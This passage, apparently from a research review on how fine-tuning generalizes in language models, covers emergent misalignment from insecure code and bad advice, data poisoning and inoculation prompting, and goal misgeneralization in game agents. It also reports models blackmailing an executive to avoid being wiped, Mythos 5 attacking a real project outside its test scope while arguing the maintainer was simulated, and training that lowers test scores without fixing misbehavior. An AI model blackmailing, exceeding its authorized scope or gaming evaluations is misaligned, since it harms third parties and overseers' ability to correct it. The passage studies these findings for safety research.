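- Removing examples that mentioned countries or their capitals did not prevent the decline on questions about capitals, so the model had not simply memorized more facts that conflicted with the test.
- Keeping only examples that came with a supplied text, about 30 percent of the data, did not prevent it either.
- Removing the quarter of those examples that the model predicted best without the text almost eliminated it.

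The decline therefore comes from examples where the text repeats facts the model has already memorized, such as a question about Lionel Messi's national team with an overview of his career. The model can answer these from the text or from memory. Other examples, such as ranking players by a supplied table of scores, require the model to use the text.

As in gradient starvation, examples lose influence once the model predicts them confidently. Suppose the model initially gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 on examples where it needs the text and 0.6 on examples where it also knows the fact. The errors are 0.8 and 0.4, so the examples that need the text have more influence, and the model learns to attend to the text. Later the probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.95. The errors are then 0.01 and 0.05, so the examples with known facts have five times as much influence. For these examples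 memory is the stronger cue, so shifting attention back to memory lowers the loss further. Goyal and colleagues derived this sequence for a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions. In Llama, average attention to the supplied text also rose and then fell, although they do not claim that this caused the change in answers.

The more general behavior appeared first and then declined, as happens when in-context learning fades during pre-training. But Llama 2 still followed the text slightly more often at the end than at the start, so it did not completely go back to relying on memory.

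Later studies support parts of this account, but they compare finished models instead of following one through training. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that added context reduced performance on a set of factual questions by 25.5, 31.9 and 13.5 percent in three base models and by 15.3, 9.5 and 4.5 percent in their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning thus made the models less sensitive to context, but the comparison cannot show whether sensitivity rose before it fell. On an opinion survey, the effect of instruction tuning differed between model families.

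*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that fine-tuning can instead make a model rely more on the supplied text. Qwen3 models that received more relevant context during fine-tuning became more accurate when the test included helpful text, but generally less accurate when the text was missing or contradicted the correct answer. Fine-tuning therefore seems to make a model rely more on whichever source, memory or the supplied text, helps it predict the training answers.

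One remedy is to add training examples in which the text contradicts the model's memory, as *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) does. Goyal and colleagues found that such examples helped only on tasks similar to those in the examples. Greater reliance on the text is also not always desirable, because a supplied document may be wrong or irrelevant.

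## Training on insecure code: when the general change wins

In the reversal experiments, fine-tuning on a fact in one order taught a model almost nothing about the other order, but fine-tuning can also change behavior far outside its data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model only to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This is the strongest case against a general tendency toward context-specific heuristics, because a narrow rule, such as adding security flaws to requested code, would have covered every training example.

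In modular addition, the general rule was also the correct one. In training on insecure code, "general" only describes how widely the behavior changes. A developer who wanted insecure code for testing security software would prefer the narrow rule.

### From flawed code to malicious answers

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a vulnerability. The model then gave some misaligned answers to unrelated prompts, such as "hey I feel bored" and "If you were ruler of the world, what are some things you'd do?" In a control version of the data, users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The answers were still insecure, but the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The effect therefore depends on the context in which the insecure code appears, as well as on the code itself.

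In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent toward people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When they asked a model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice showed no such change. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Insecure code caused less than either, partly because models trained on it often replied with code, which the grader did not count as misaligned.

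The bad answers came from a language model instructed to write them, so fine-tuning might simply have recovered those instructions. To test this, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. A single score contains much less information than a written answer, but broad misalignment still appeared in several areas. They concluded that such misalignment is "easy to specify," perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

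### Persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They trained it on activity from GPT-4o's middle layer during pre-training text, which gave 2.1 million directions, or features. They then searched for the ones behind the misalignment:

1. They measured each feature's average activity on the test questions before and after fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 based on the increase.
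2. They steered the original model with each of these, keeping incoherent answers to at most 10 percent, and kept the ten features that caused the most misalignment.
3. They steered the misaligned models away from each of the ten, which reduced their misalignment.

The strongest feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, particularly those that tell the model to play a character. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm. Among the models the researchers examined, the rise in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. Its activity rose even when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, although those models gave no misaligned answers to the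 test questions.

Their explanation starts with pre-training, during which a model learns to predict the words of many kinds of character. A villain who gives bad medical advice is also likely to recommend crimes. Strengthening the representation of such a character lowers the loss by making the bad advice in the fine-tuning data more probable, but it also affects everything else the model associates with the character.

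The method is somewhat biased toward this kind of explanation. Features learned from pre-training text can only describe a change in terms of what the model represented on that text, so they could miss a narrow feature that fine-tuning had created. The steering results do not have this problem, because they show directly that the old features can produce or suppress the behavior. But no single persona explains all the misbehavior, since models trained on different data misbehaved in different ways, and none matched the pattern that steering with any one feature produced.

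Repairing the insecure-code model took very little data. After 35 training steps on secure code, about 120 examples, 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. After the same number of steps on correct health advice, 0.5 percent were. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior did not fully return to their original level. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Training on health advice seems to have suppressed the broad change while leaving more of the coding habit in place.

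### Forcing the narrow solution

It is not obvious why training a model on bad answers about one subject doesn't simply produce a model that answers badly on that subject and behaves normally elsewhere. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained such a model and compared it with one that had become broadly misaligned. They used 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not produce the narrow model, because the model either became broadly misaligned or hardly learned the bad advice.

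They succeeded by adding a penalty to the loss:

cross-entropy on bad medical advice + β × KL divergence on other subjects

The KL divergence, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), measures how much two models' next-token probabilities, *p* and *q*, differ, and is zero when they are identical. Here it compares the fine-tuned model with the original. The strength of the penalty is set by β, which goes up to a million in one setup.

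| Training data or method | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice alone | About 60% | About 40% |
| Diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | Up to 65% | 0% |

A score of 0 percent did not always mean that the model had learned only the narrow behavior. Some models trained with a weaker penalty passed the general test but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights. The comparison therefore used only models trained with penalties strong enough to prevent this.

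Turner and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions on two properties. One is *efficiency*, the ability to reach a low loss with a small weight norm, measured here on the weights that fine-tuning added. It is close to the circuit efficiency that Varma and colleagues used to explain grokking. Turner and colleagues scaled the added weights by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each size. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and even then their loss was higher than that of the general solutions.

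*Stability* is how well a solution withstands small changes to its weights. If **x** is the added weights and **y** is random noise at right angles to them, the changed weights are

**x**′ = √(1 − ε²) **x** + ε**y**

At ε = 0.6, for example, the result is 0.8**x** + 0.6**y**. At every noise level, the loss increased more for the narrow solutions than for the general ones.

The researchers also started from a narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and continued training on the same bad medical advice. The models became broadly misaligned. They were already giving bad medical advice before the penalty was removed, so the penalty had been preventing gradient descent from moving them away from the narrow solution.

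These results held for three kinds of fine-tuning, all at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. The simplest adds the same trained vector to the layer's activity for every input. This vector cannot detect medical questions, so its narrow version must depend on later layers responding to it differently when the question is medical. The other two use low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to a weight matrix, and the adapters' output depends on the input.

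### Why a detector can cost more

The model of the cow and the grass can also illustrate why the general change requires less weight. Suppose that the strength of the harmful behavior is

3*u* + *vm*

where *m* is 1 for medical questions and 0 for others. The weight *u* acts on a direction that makes the model harmful on every subject, and *v* acts through a detector for medical questions. The factor of 3 is an assumption. It stands for a direction that pre-training has already connected to many later components, so that a small push has a large effect.

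If all the training questions are medical and the target is 1, any pair of weights with 3*u* + *v* = 1 fits. Starting from zero, gradient descent with squared error ends at *u* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.1, the same numbers as for the grass and the cow. The behavior then has a strength of 1 on medical questions and 0.9 on all others. The purely narrow solution, *u* = 0 and *v* = 1, has a norm of 1, compared with 0.32 for the solution gradient descent reaches. In both examples, gradient descent favors the stronger signal, which produces a shortcut when that signal is tied to a context and a broad change when it is not.

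But this model does not explain why the narrow solution reverted. At *u* = 0 and *v* = 1 its training loss is zero, so gradient descent without weight decay would stay there. The real narrow solutions had a higher loss on the medical data than the general ones, so training could still lower the loss by moving away from them.

Commenters on Turner and colleagues' post suggested why a general solution might fit even the medical examples better. A model that gives bad advice only on medical questions has to detect which questions are medical, and some are borderline, such as a question about jaw pain that might belong to dentistry. Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes, even rare ones. Suppose a detector works 95 percent of the time, and the model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 when it works and 0.01 when it fails. The average loss is 0.33. A model with no detector that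 always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.8 has a loss of only 0.22, even though it gives the bad answer a lower probability on average than the model with the detector. This remains a hypothesis, but it could be tested by checking whether the narrow model is less confident in its bad advice when a question is less clearly medical.

Another commenter pointed out that the extra penalty could by itself explain the narrow solution's higher loss, since adding a second objective usually makes a model worse at the first. A different training method might find a narrow solution that fits just as well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for one in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by training one model on one dataset with 29 learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced a model with similar or lower training loss and better behavior on other subjects. This is evidence that such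 a solution isn't easy to reach, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

Turner and colleagues also obtained narrow models by training repeatedly on very few examples. With the smallest adapter, about four distinct examples produced a narrow change, while five sometimes produced broad misalignment. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases all their misaligned answers were in Mandarin. The result resembles the critical dataset size in modular addition, because memorizing a handful of answers may take less weight than changing the model's general behavior.

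### What pre-training supplies

The cost argument holds only if a strong, broad direction exists before fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such a direction in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering normally behaving models with individual features made up to 62 percent of their answers misaligned. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

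If the direction comes from villains in general, changing the pre-training text about AI should not remove it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models whose pre-training data portrayed AI differently. The portrayals changed how often the models misbehaved before fine-tuning, but all four of the paper's main models became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on any of three harmful datasets.

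In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models, including emergently misaligned ones, with the same neuron before fine-tuning. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pre-training. Their companion study found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, so reusing a neuron usually means reusing a recognizable concept, along with its existing connections to the output.

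Different fine-tuned models also seem to change in similar places. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by their connection to a misalignment direction, and three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every fine-tuned model. Zhang and colleagues successfully used the model's activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterward, so what the model already contained helped determine where the change would appear.

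When training reuses a feature the model already has, the breadth of the change depends on what that feature applies to, so reuse alone does not make the change general. A feature for a villain applies to almost any subject, so it has broad effects even when the training data concern only medicine. In Laubrock's experiment with AI-written news, the model also reused features it already had, but they led to errors on chats.

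### Confining the change with a prompt

Changing the context of the training examples can prevent the spread without changing the answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) gave each training example a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) that described the unwanted trait. They removed the prompt before testing.

They first tried this on math problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. A GPT-4.1 model trained on these in the ordinary way learned both habits. When the training prompt was "You always speak in Spanish," the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. For insecure code, they used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." This nearly eliminated the broad misalignment, but the model still wrote insecure code without the prompt. The same prompt also worked on a dataset of reward hacking,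 in which the answers exploit flaws in how a task is graded, and on one of unusual artistic preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The artistic dataset had caused misalignment although its answers were not harmful.

The prompt has to describe the behavior. A prompt saying that the model's code often had subtle errors worked, but a similarly worded prompt that did not mention errors failed, as did a meaningless string of characters. The researchers also tested a model that they had first trained to speak Spanish whenever its prompt said "You are Bob." That sentence then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. A similar sentence about Alice, whom the model had learned to associate with capital letters, had a weaker effect.

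Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the weights to change. This is a practical use of gradient starvation, because once the prompt has made malicious answers likely, the gradient toward a generally malicious persona is weaker. The prompt does not specify which flaws to put in the code, so the model still has to learn those. The same explanation covers Betley and colleagues' control, in which the insecure code is requested for a security class and so can be explained without malice.

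Inoculation confines the trait but does not necessarily remove it. A short test prompt about the security of the model's code could still bring out broad misalignment, even though that prompt was not in the training data. Small changes in wording also mattered. Prompts that mentioned "malice" worked better than ones that only mentioned being "evil."

Models can also learn to limit the broad change to one context if the training data contrast that context with others. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 answers with insecure code to requests containing a trigger string and 6,000 answers with secure code to requests without it. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, but only when the trigger was present.

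Adding clean examples under a different prompt can undo the benefit of inoculation. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained a model on reward-hacking examples with a prompt stating that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. Under that prompt, 7 percent of its answers were misaligned, about the same as before training. When 80 percent of the training examples were instead clean ones with an ordinary prompt, the rate under the grading-script prompt rose to 16 percent. The rate under the ordinary prompt did not change.

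Their explanation is a regression model much like the one with *u* and *v*. In the reward-hacking examples, the task and the prompt always occur together, and a penalty on large weights favors linking the bad behavior to the task. The clean examples contain a similar task without the bad behavior, so the regression links the behavior to the prompt instead. Whether a model learns a context-specific rule from an example therefore depends on the rest of the training set.

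### Rates and how they are measured

Emergent misalignment is usually partial. Even without the KL penalty, the model trained on bad medical advice gave acceptable answers to most general questions. The effect also depends on the training data and the starting model. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, 25 percent bad health advice was enough to cause mild misalignment, but insecure code had to make up 75 percent. Training on reward hacking in real coding tasks caused no broad misalignment by the main measure, although it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. Different OLMo3 checkpoints reacted differently to the same insecure-code training.

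Some of the variation comes from the tests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that changing the judge or threshold substantially changes the measured rate for the same answers, and that the usual test does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) investigated why studies disagree about whether mixing in harmless data prevents the effect. In two sizes of Qwen-2.5, much of the disagreement came from the length of the test prompts, with longer prompts substantially changing the measured misalignment. Comparisons between models tested in the same way, such as the narrow and general versions of the medical-advice model, are therefore more reliable than any single rate.

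## Alignment training that does not carry over to new situations

Training on insecure code changed how models answered questions unrelated to programming. Developers want good behavior to spread as easily, because they cannot train a model on every situation it will face, but it often spreads much less. An early sign of this came from fictional dilemmas that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2025. In one, a model with access to a company's emails learns that the company is about to wipe it and that the man in charge is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes tried to blackmail him. Claude 4 was among them, although the kind of training it received had been enough to make earlier models behave well in ordinary conversations.

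In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies for such behavior and considered whether training had accidentally rewarded it or whether it had spread from training on other skills. They gave experimental models more reinforcement learning and took the resulting improvement in behavior as evidence against both explanations. But that training used only environments designed to teach harmlessness, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effects of training on other skills.

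They now attribute the misbehavior to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, such as a way to send email, but in the dilemmas it acts through tools. They suggest that in such unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned about AI characters in pre-training, including from science fiction. Results from a dilemma about sabotaging cancer research support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. Part of its good behavior therefore depended on the AI's name, which has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong.

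### Training on dilemmas like the test

Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehavior on three test dilemmas (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

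Next, they generated new responses to such dilemmas with an added instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and work within established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both the earlier and the new responses, but it discussed its values and the ethics of the situation more often in the new ones. Training on the new responses worked much better.

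In a third dataset, the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. One user, a security engineer for a power grid, asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to act on more of the network without human approval. The assistant, whose own survival is not at stake, discusses the trade-offs and suggests ways to respond faster while keeping human oversight.

| Data used for the extra training | Tokens | Misbehavior on the test |
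|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, ordinary good behavior | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on advice matched the best result from training on test-like dilemmas, with one twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers many more kinds of misbehavior, ahead of models trained on either amount of test-like data. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on cases like the test lowered the test score without reducing misbehavior on separate audits. Such training is risky because the developer loses a warning sign while the problem remains.

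The same pattern appears in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the test-like dilemmas, almost never used blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. The two models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

### Documents and stories

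The other approach starts earlier, with a base model that has not yet learned to act as an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues trained such models on synthetic documents, written like blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. They then gave the models a small amount of ordinary chat training. With a large set of documents and an emphasis on stories about well-behaved AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. These figures cannot be compared with those in the table because they come from different models and only one kind of dilemma.

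Many of the stories describe ordinary but difficult conversations with users, and none are about blackmail or similar temptations. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories narrate a character's thoughts as well as its actions, and often show the character setting boundaries or staying calm under pressure. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether these details matter, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work as well.

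A model could also learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Among the experimental models, those with better factual recall answered open-ended questions more in line with the constitution, and those that answered this way blackmailed less. However, the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved all three separately. The models also still reported different beliefs for Claude than for themselves. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think."

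The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. This agrees with earlier research that *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes, in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behavior learned in fine-tuning but left behavior from pre-training largely intact. The reinforcement learning was a mild test of persistence, though, because it also aimed at harmlessness. Training that rewarded something else might have erased the benefits.

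### Why reasons might help

Examples of good behavior are consistent with more than one rule, just as photographs of cows on grass are. Every dilemma in the first dataset has a recognizable format, with an AI agent, a strong goal and a tempting opportunity, and in every one the tempting action would also deceive or harm someone. A model can fit the decisions by responding to either the format or the potential for deception or harm, but the format is absent when a user asks for advice or a story describes a different kind of conflict.

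When responses include reasons, the model has to predict text that it cannot infer from the format alone. Suppose each response also names which of eight equally common principles is at stake. A model that recognizes only the format can soon give the right decision a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.01, so the decision contributes almost no gradient. But it can only predict the principle at chance, for a loss of ln 8 = 2.08. To reduce that loss, it has to represent what is wrong in each case, and the same representation can apply in many situations. Similarly, in Qin and colleagues' grammar experiments, sentences that the model only had to copy taught it the structure it later used in questions.

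This helps only if the model's actions depend on the representation behind its explanations, and they may not. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, explained addition by the school method but computed sums in another way. Reasons might instead help because the model learns to write down ethical considerations before acting and then continues consistently with what it has written. In one example, a model trained on the advice data goes through five options, rejects blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethics, and accepts the shutdown. Researchers could test the two explanations by making the trained model act without writing anything first. If it still behaved well, training would have changed more than its habit of writing out its deliberations.

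More varied data might explain some of these results, but not all of them. In the last step of producing the advice, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each response to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent, although the users' dilemmas were just as varied. Variety could still explain why advice did better than test-like dilemmas on the audits. In a separate experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to chats used for reinforcement learning, but left the users' requests unchanged. The tools didn't help answer those requests, yet the models improved slightly but significantly faster on the dilemmas.

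Besides differing in their reasons, the rewritten responses may have shown better judgment than the originals, or been less like what the model would have written anyway. The ordinary examples of good behavior were the model's own outputs, selected by a filter, so training on them may have changed the model little, as in gradient starvation. One of the researchers' variations fits this explanation. They report that training on very well-behaved responses reduces misbehavior further if the responses follow a prompt to be ruthless. This is inoculation prompting in reverse, because the prompt makes good behavior more surprising.

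A cleaner test of whether the reasons matter would keep the decisions the same and replace each explanation with one that is just as long and surprising but irrelevant to the ethics of the case. Kutasov and colleagues do not report such a test. They recommend combining explanations of the principles with examples of good behavior, which worked best in their experience.

### Predicting how far training will spread

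Anthropic had used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but in December 2026 Lindsey wrote for the company's interpretability team that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The team wants to predict how training will shape a model's alignment, and it now studies the basic science of generalization. It also works on tracing the causes of unwanted behavior and on detecting misbehavior that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning.

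One attempt at such predictions comes from Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate copies of four open models on 49 of them, one value per copy. They then measured how each copy's choices changed in 11,188 scenarios where two values conflict. If *a* is how often the original model sides with a value and *a*′ is how often the trained copy does, the effect of training is

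(*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if *a*′ is at least *a*, and (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* otherwise

A rise from 60 to 80 percent gives 0.5, because training has closed half the gap to 100 percent. A fall from 60 to 30 percent gives −0.5.

The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted how training on one affected the other, with a correlation of only 0.05. If models generalized by the meaning of the words, training on one value should mostly have strengthened values with similar descriptions. Similarity in the models' internal activity on responses that supported or opposed each value, measured before training, was a better predictor, with a correlation of up to 0.45. A measure that gives a pair of values the same score whichever one is trained could reach at most 0.89.

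We would expect this if training spreads along representations the model already has, as it seems to in emergent misalignment. Such spreading may also explain why adding a value to a list can have odd side effects. Liu and colleagues mention earlier research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Still, a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranking of effects, and the researchers did not test whether altering the representations would change the effects.

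Training against specific failures can also carry over fairly well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once while preserving the model's general ability. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Optimizing for several benchmarks makes a rule that fits the format of only one less useful. But the new tests still measured the same kind of failure as the old ones, so the change in situation was smaller than going from giving advice to acting under threat of a shutdown.

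A year after the blackmail tests, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues) described four more kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Judging an attack harmful and attacking anyway

A model may judge a situation correctly when asked about it but act against that judgment when it has a task to complete. The clearest example comes from a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization. Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to break into a simulated network, but it had internet access and attacked a real software project outside the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned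 actions in nine of 43 runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation without internet access. They started just before a key step in the attack and gave the model a summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise and that the internet was real. In some runs they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

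With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behavior did not change. Even with all 16 additions, which gave it facts from which it could have concluded that it should not attack, it continued to attack or to prepare an attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

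Other models showed the gap too. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked under conditions where they had said that attacking would cause harm. The size of the gap depended partly on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalized less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They did not test this, and their experiments do not identify the internal cause. The model may not consider harm while it works, even though prompting can elicit the correct judgment. Or it may represent the harm internally without this affecting what it does. The written reasoning is compatible with both explanations. It mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57 percent of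 the runs with an attack, depending on the model. Probes and interventions on the model's internal activity during the task could help distinguish the two.

A third possibility is that the model reasons toward whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave invalid arguments that the person was simulated. For example, it cited a file in the project for an AI coding assistant, though many real programmers use such assistants. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but they had no access to its details. Anthropic, which did have access, examined Mythos 5's training after a similar incident but could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

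Newer Claude models behaved better in a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2 percent of runs. The improvement could come from better alignment or from a heuristic that produces good behavior only when a situation looks like a test.

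## The CoinRun agent and the risk of misgeneralized goals

The attack by Mythos 5 could reflect a goal that training had produced or a habit that the situation triggered, and we can't tell which from transcripts alone. Such questions are easier to study in video games, because the reward is explicit and researchers can build levels where two possible goals lead the agent to different places. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used such levels in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to give the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions even though training rewarded the right behavior.

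### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, an agent (here a network that receives the screen image and picks the next move) starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to a random place, the agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

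An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so a low failure rate doesn't show that the agent is pursuing the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 percent, and the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava may explain the whole difference. In one level the agent kept jumping against the right wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The coin may have had some influence, though, since Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed it less often than an agent that treats the coin as invisible.

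Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares reduced them further. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in only the rightmost 20 percent of the level still learned to find coins throughout the level.

The original agent's two parts had learned different substitutes for "get the coin," even though the same reward had trained both. The actor, which chooses moves, had learned to move right, while the critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come, had learned to value the wall at the end of the level. The critic's predictions were much higher there than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the critic's prediction peaked just before it, but the agent ran on through the wall all 114 times that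 it got there.

Two maze experiments suggest why an agent learns one goal rather than another. After learning to reach a yellow line, an agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and went to the gem 89 percent of the time. Scimeca and colleagues found the same preference for color in image classifiers. In the other maze, the agent needed keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an easier target to learn because the agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests.

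They also propose a formal test of whether a failure is one of goals or of skill. For a path τ through an environment, they calculate

*p*(τ | agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) · η(*R*)

where the sum runs over possible goals *R* and η(*R*) is the prior probability of each. They compare this with the probability of the same path under simple rules that react to the adjacent square without any goal. If the reward is low but the path is more probable for an agent, they count the failure as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid, paths to the goal's old position had a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent, and aimless paths 0.07. The researchers generated these paths themselves instead of taking them from trained networks, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. The test also looks only at behavior, so a network can pass it without containing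 anything that resembles a goal.

### The maze agent's internal map of the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mazes with a piece of cheese at the upper right, and the agents often went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In its training mazes, the cheese could be anywhere in a 5 × 5 region of squares, so learning its exact location was useful to the agent.

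The researchers tested the agent on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner fork at some square. It reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4 percent accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps along the path. An agent whose only goal was to reach the cheese as fast as possible would ignore the straight-line distance, since it can't walk through walls.

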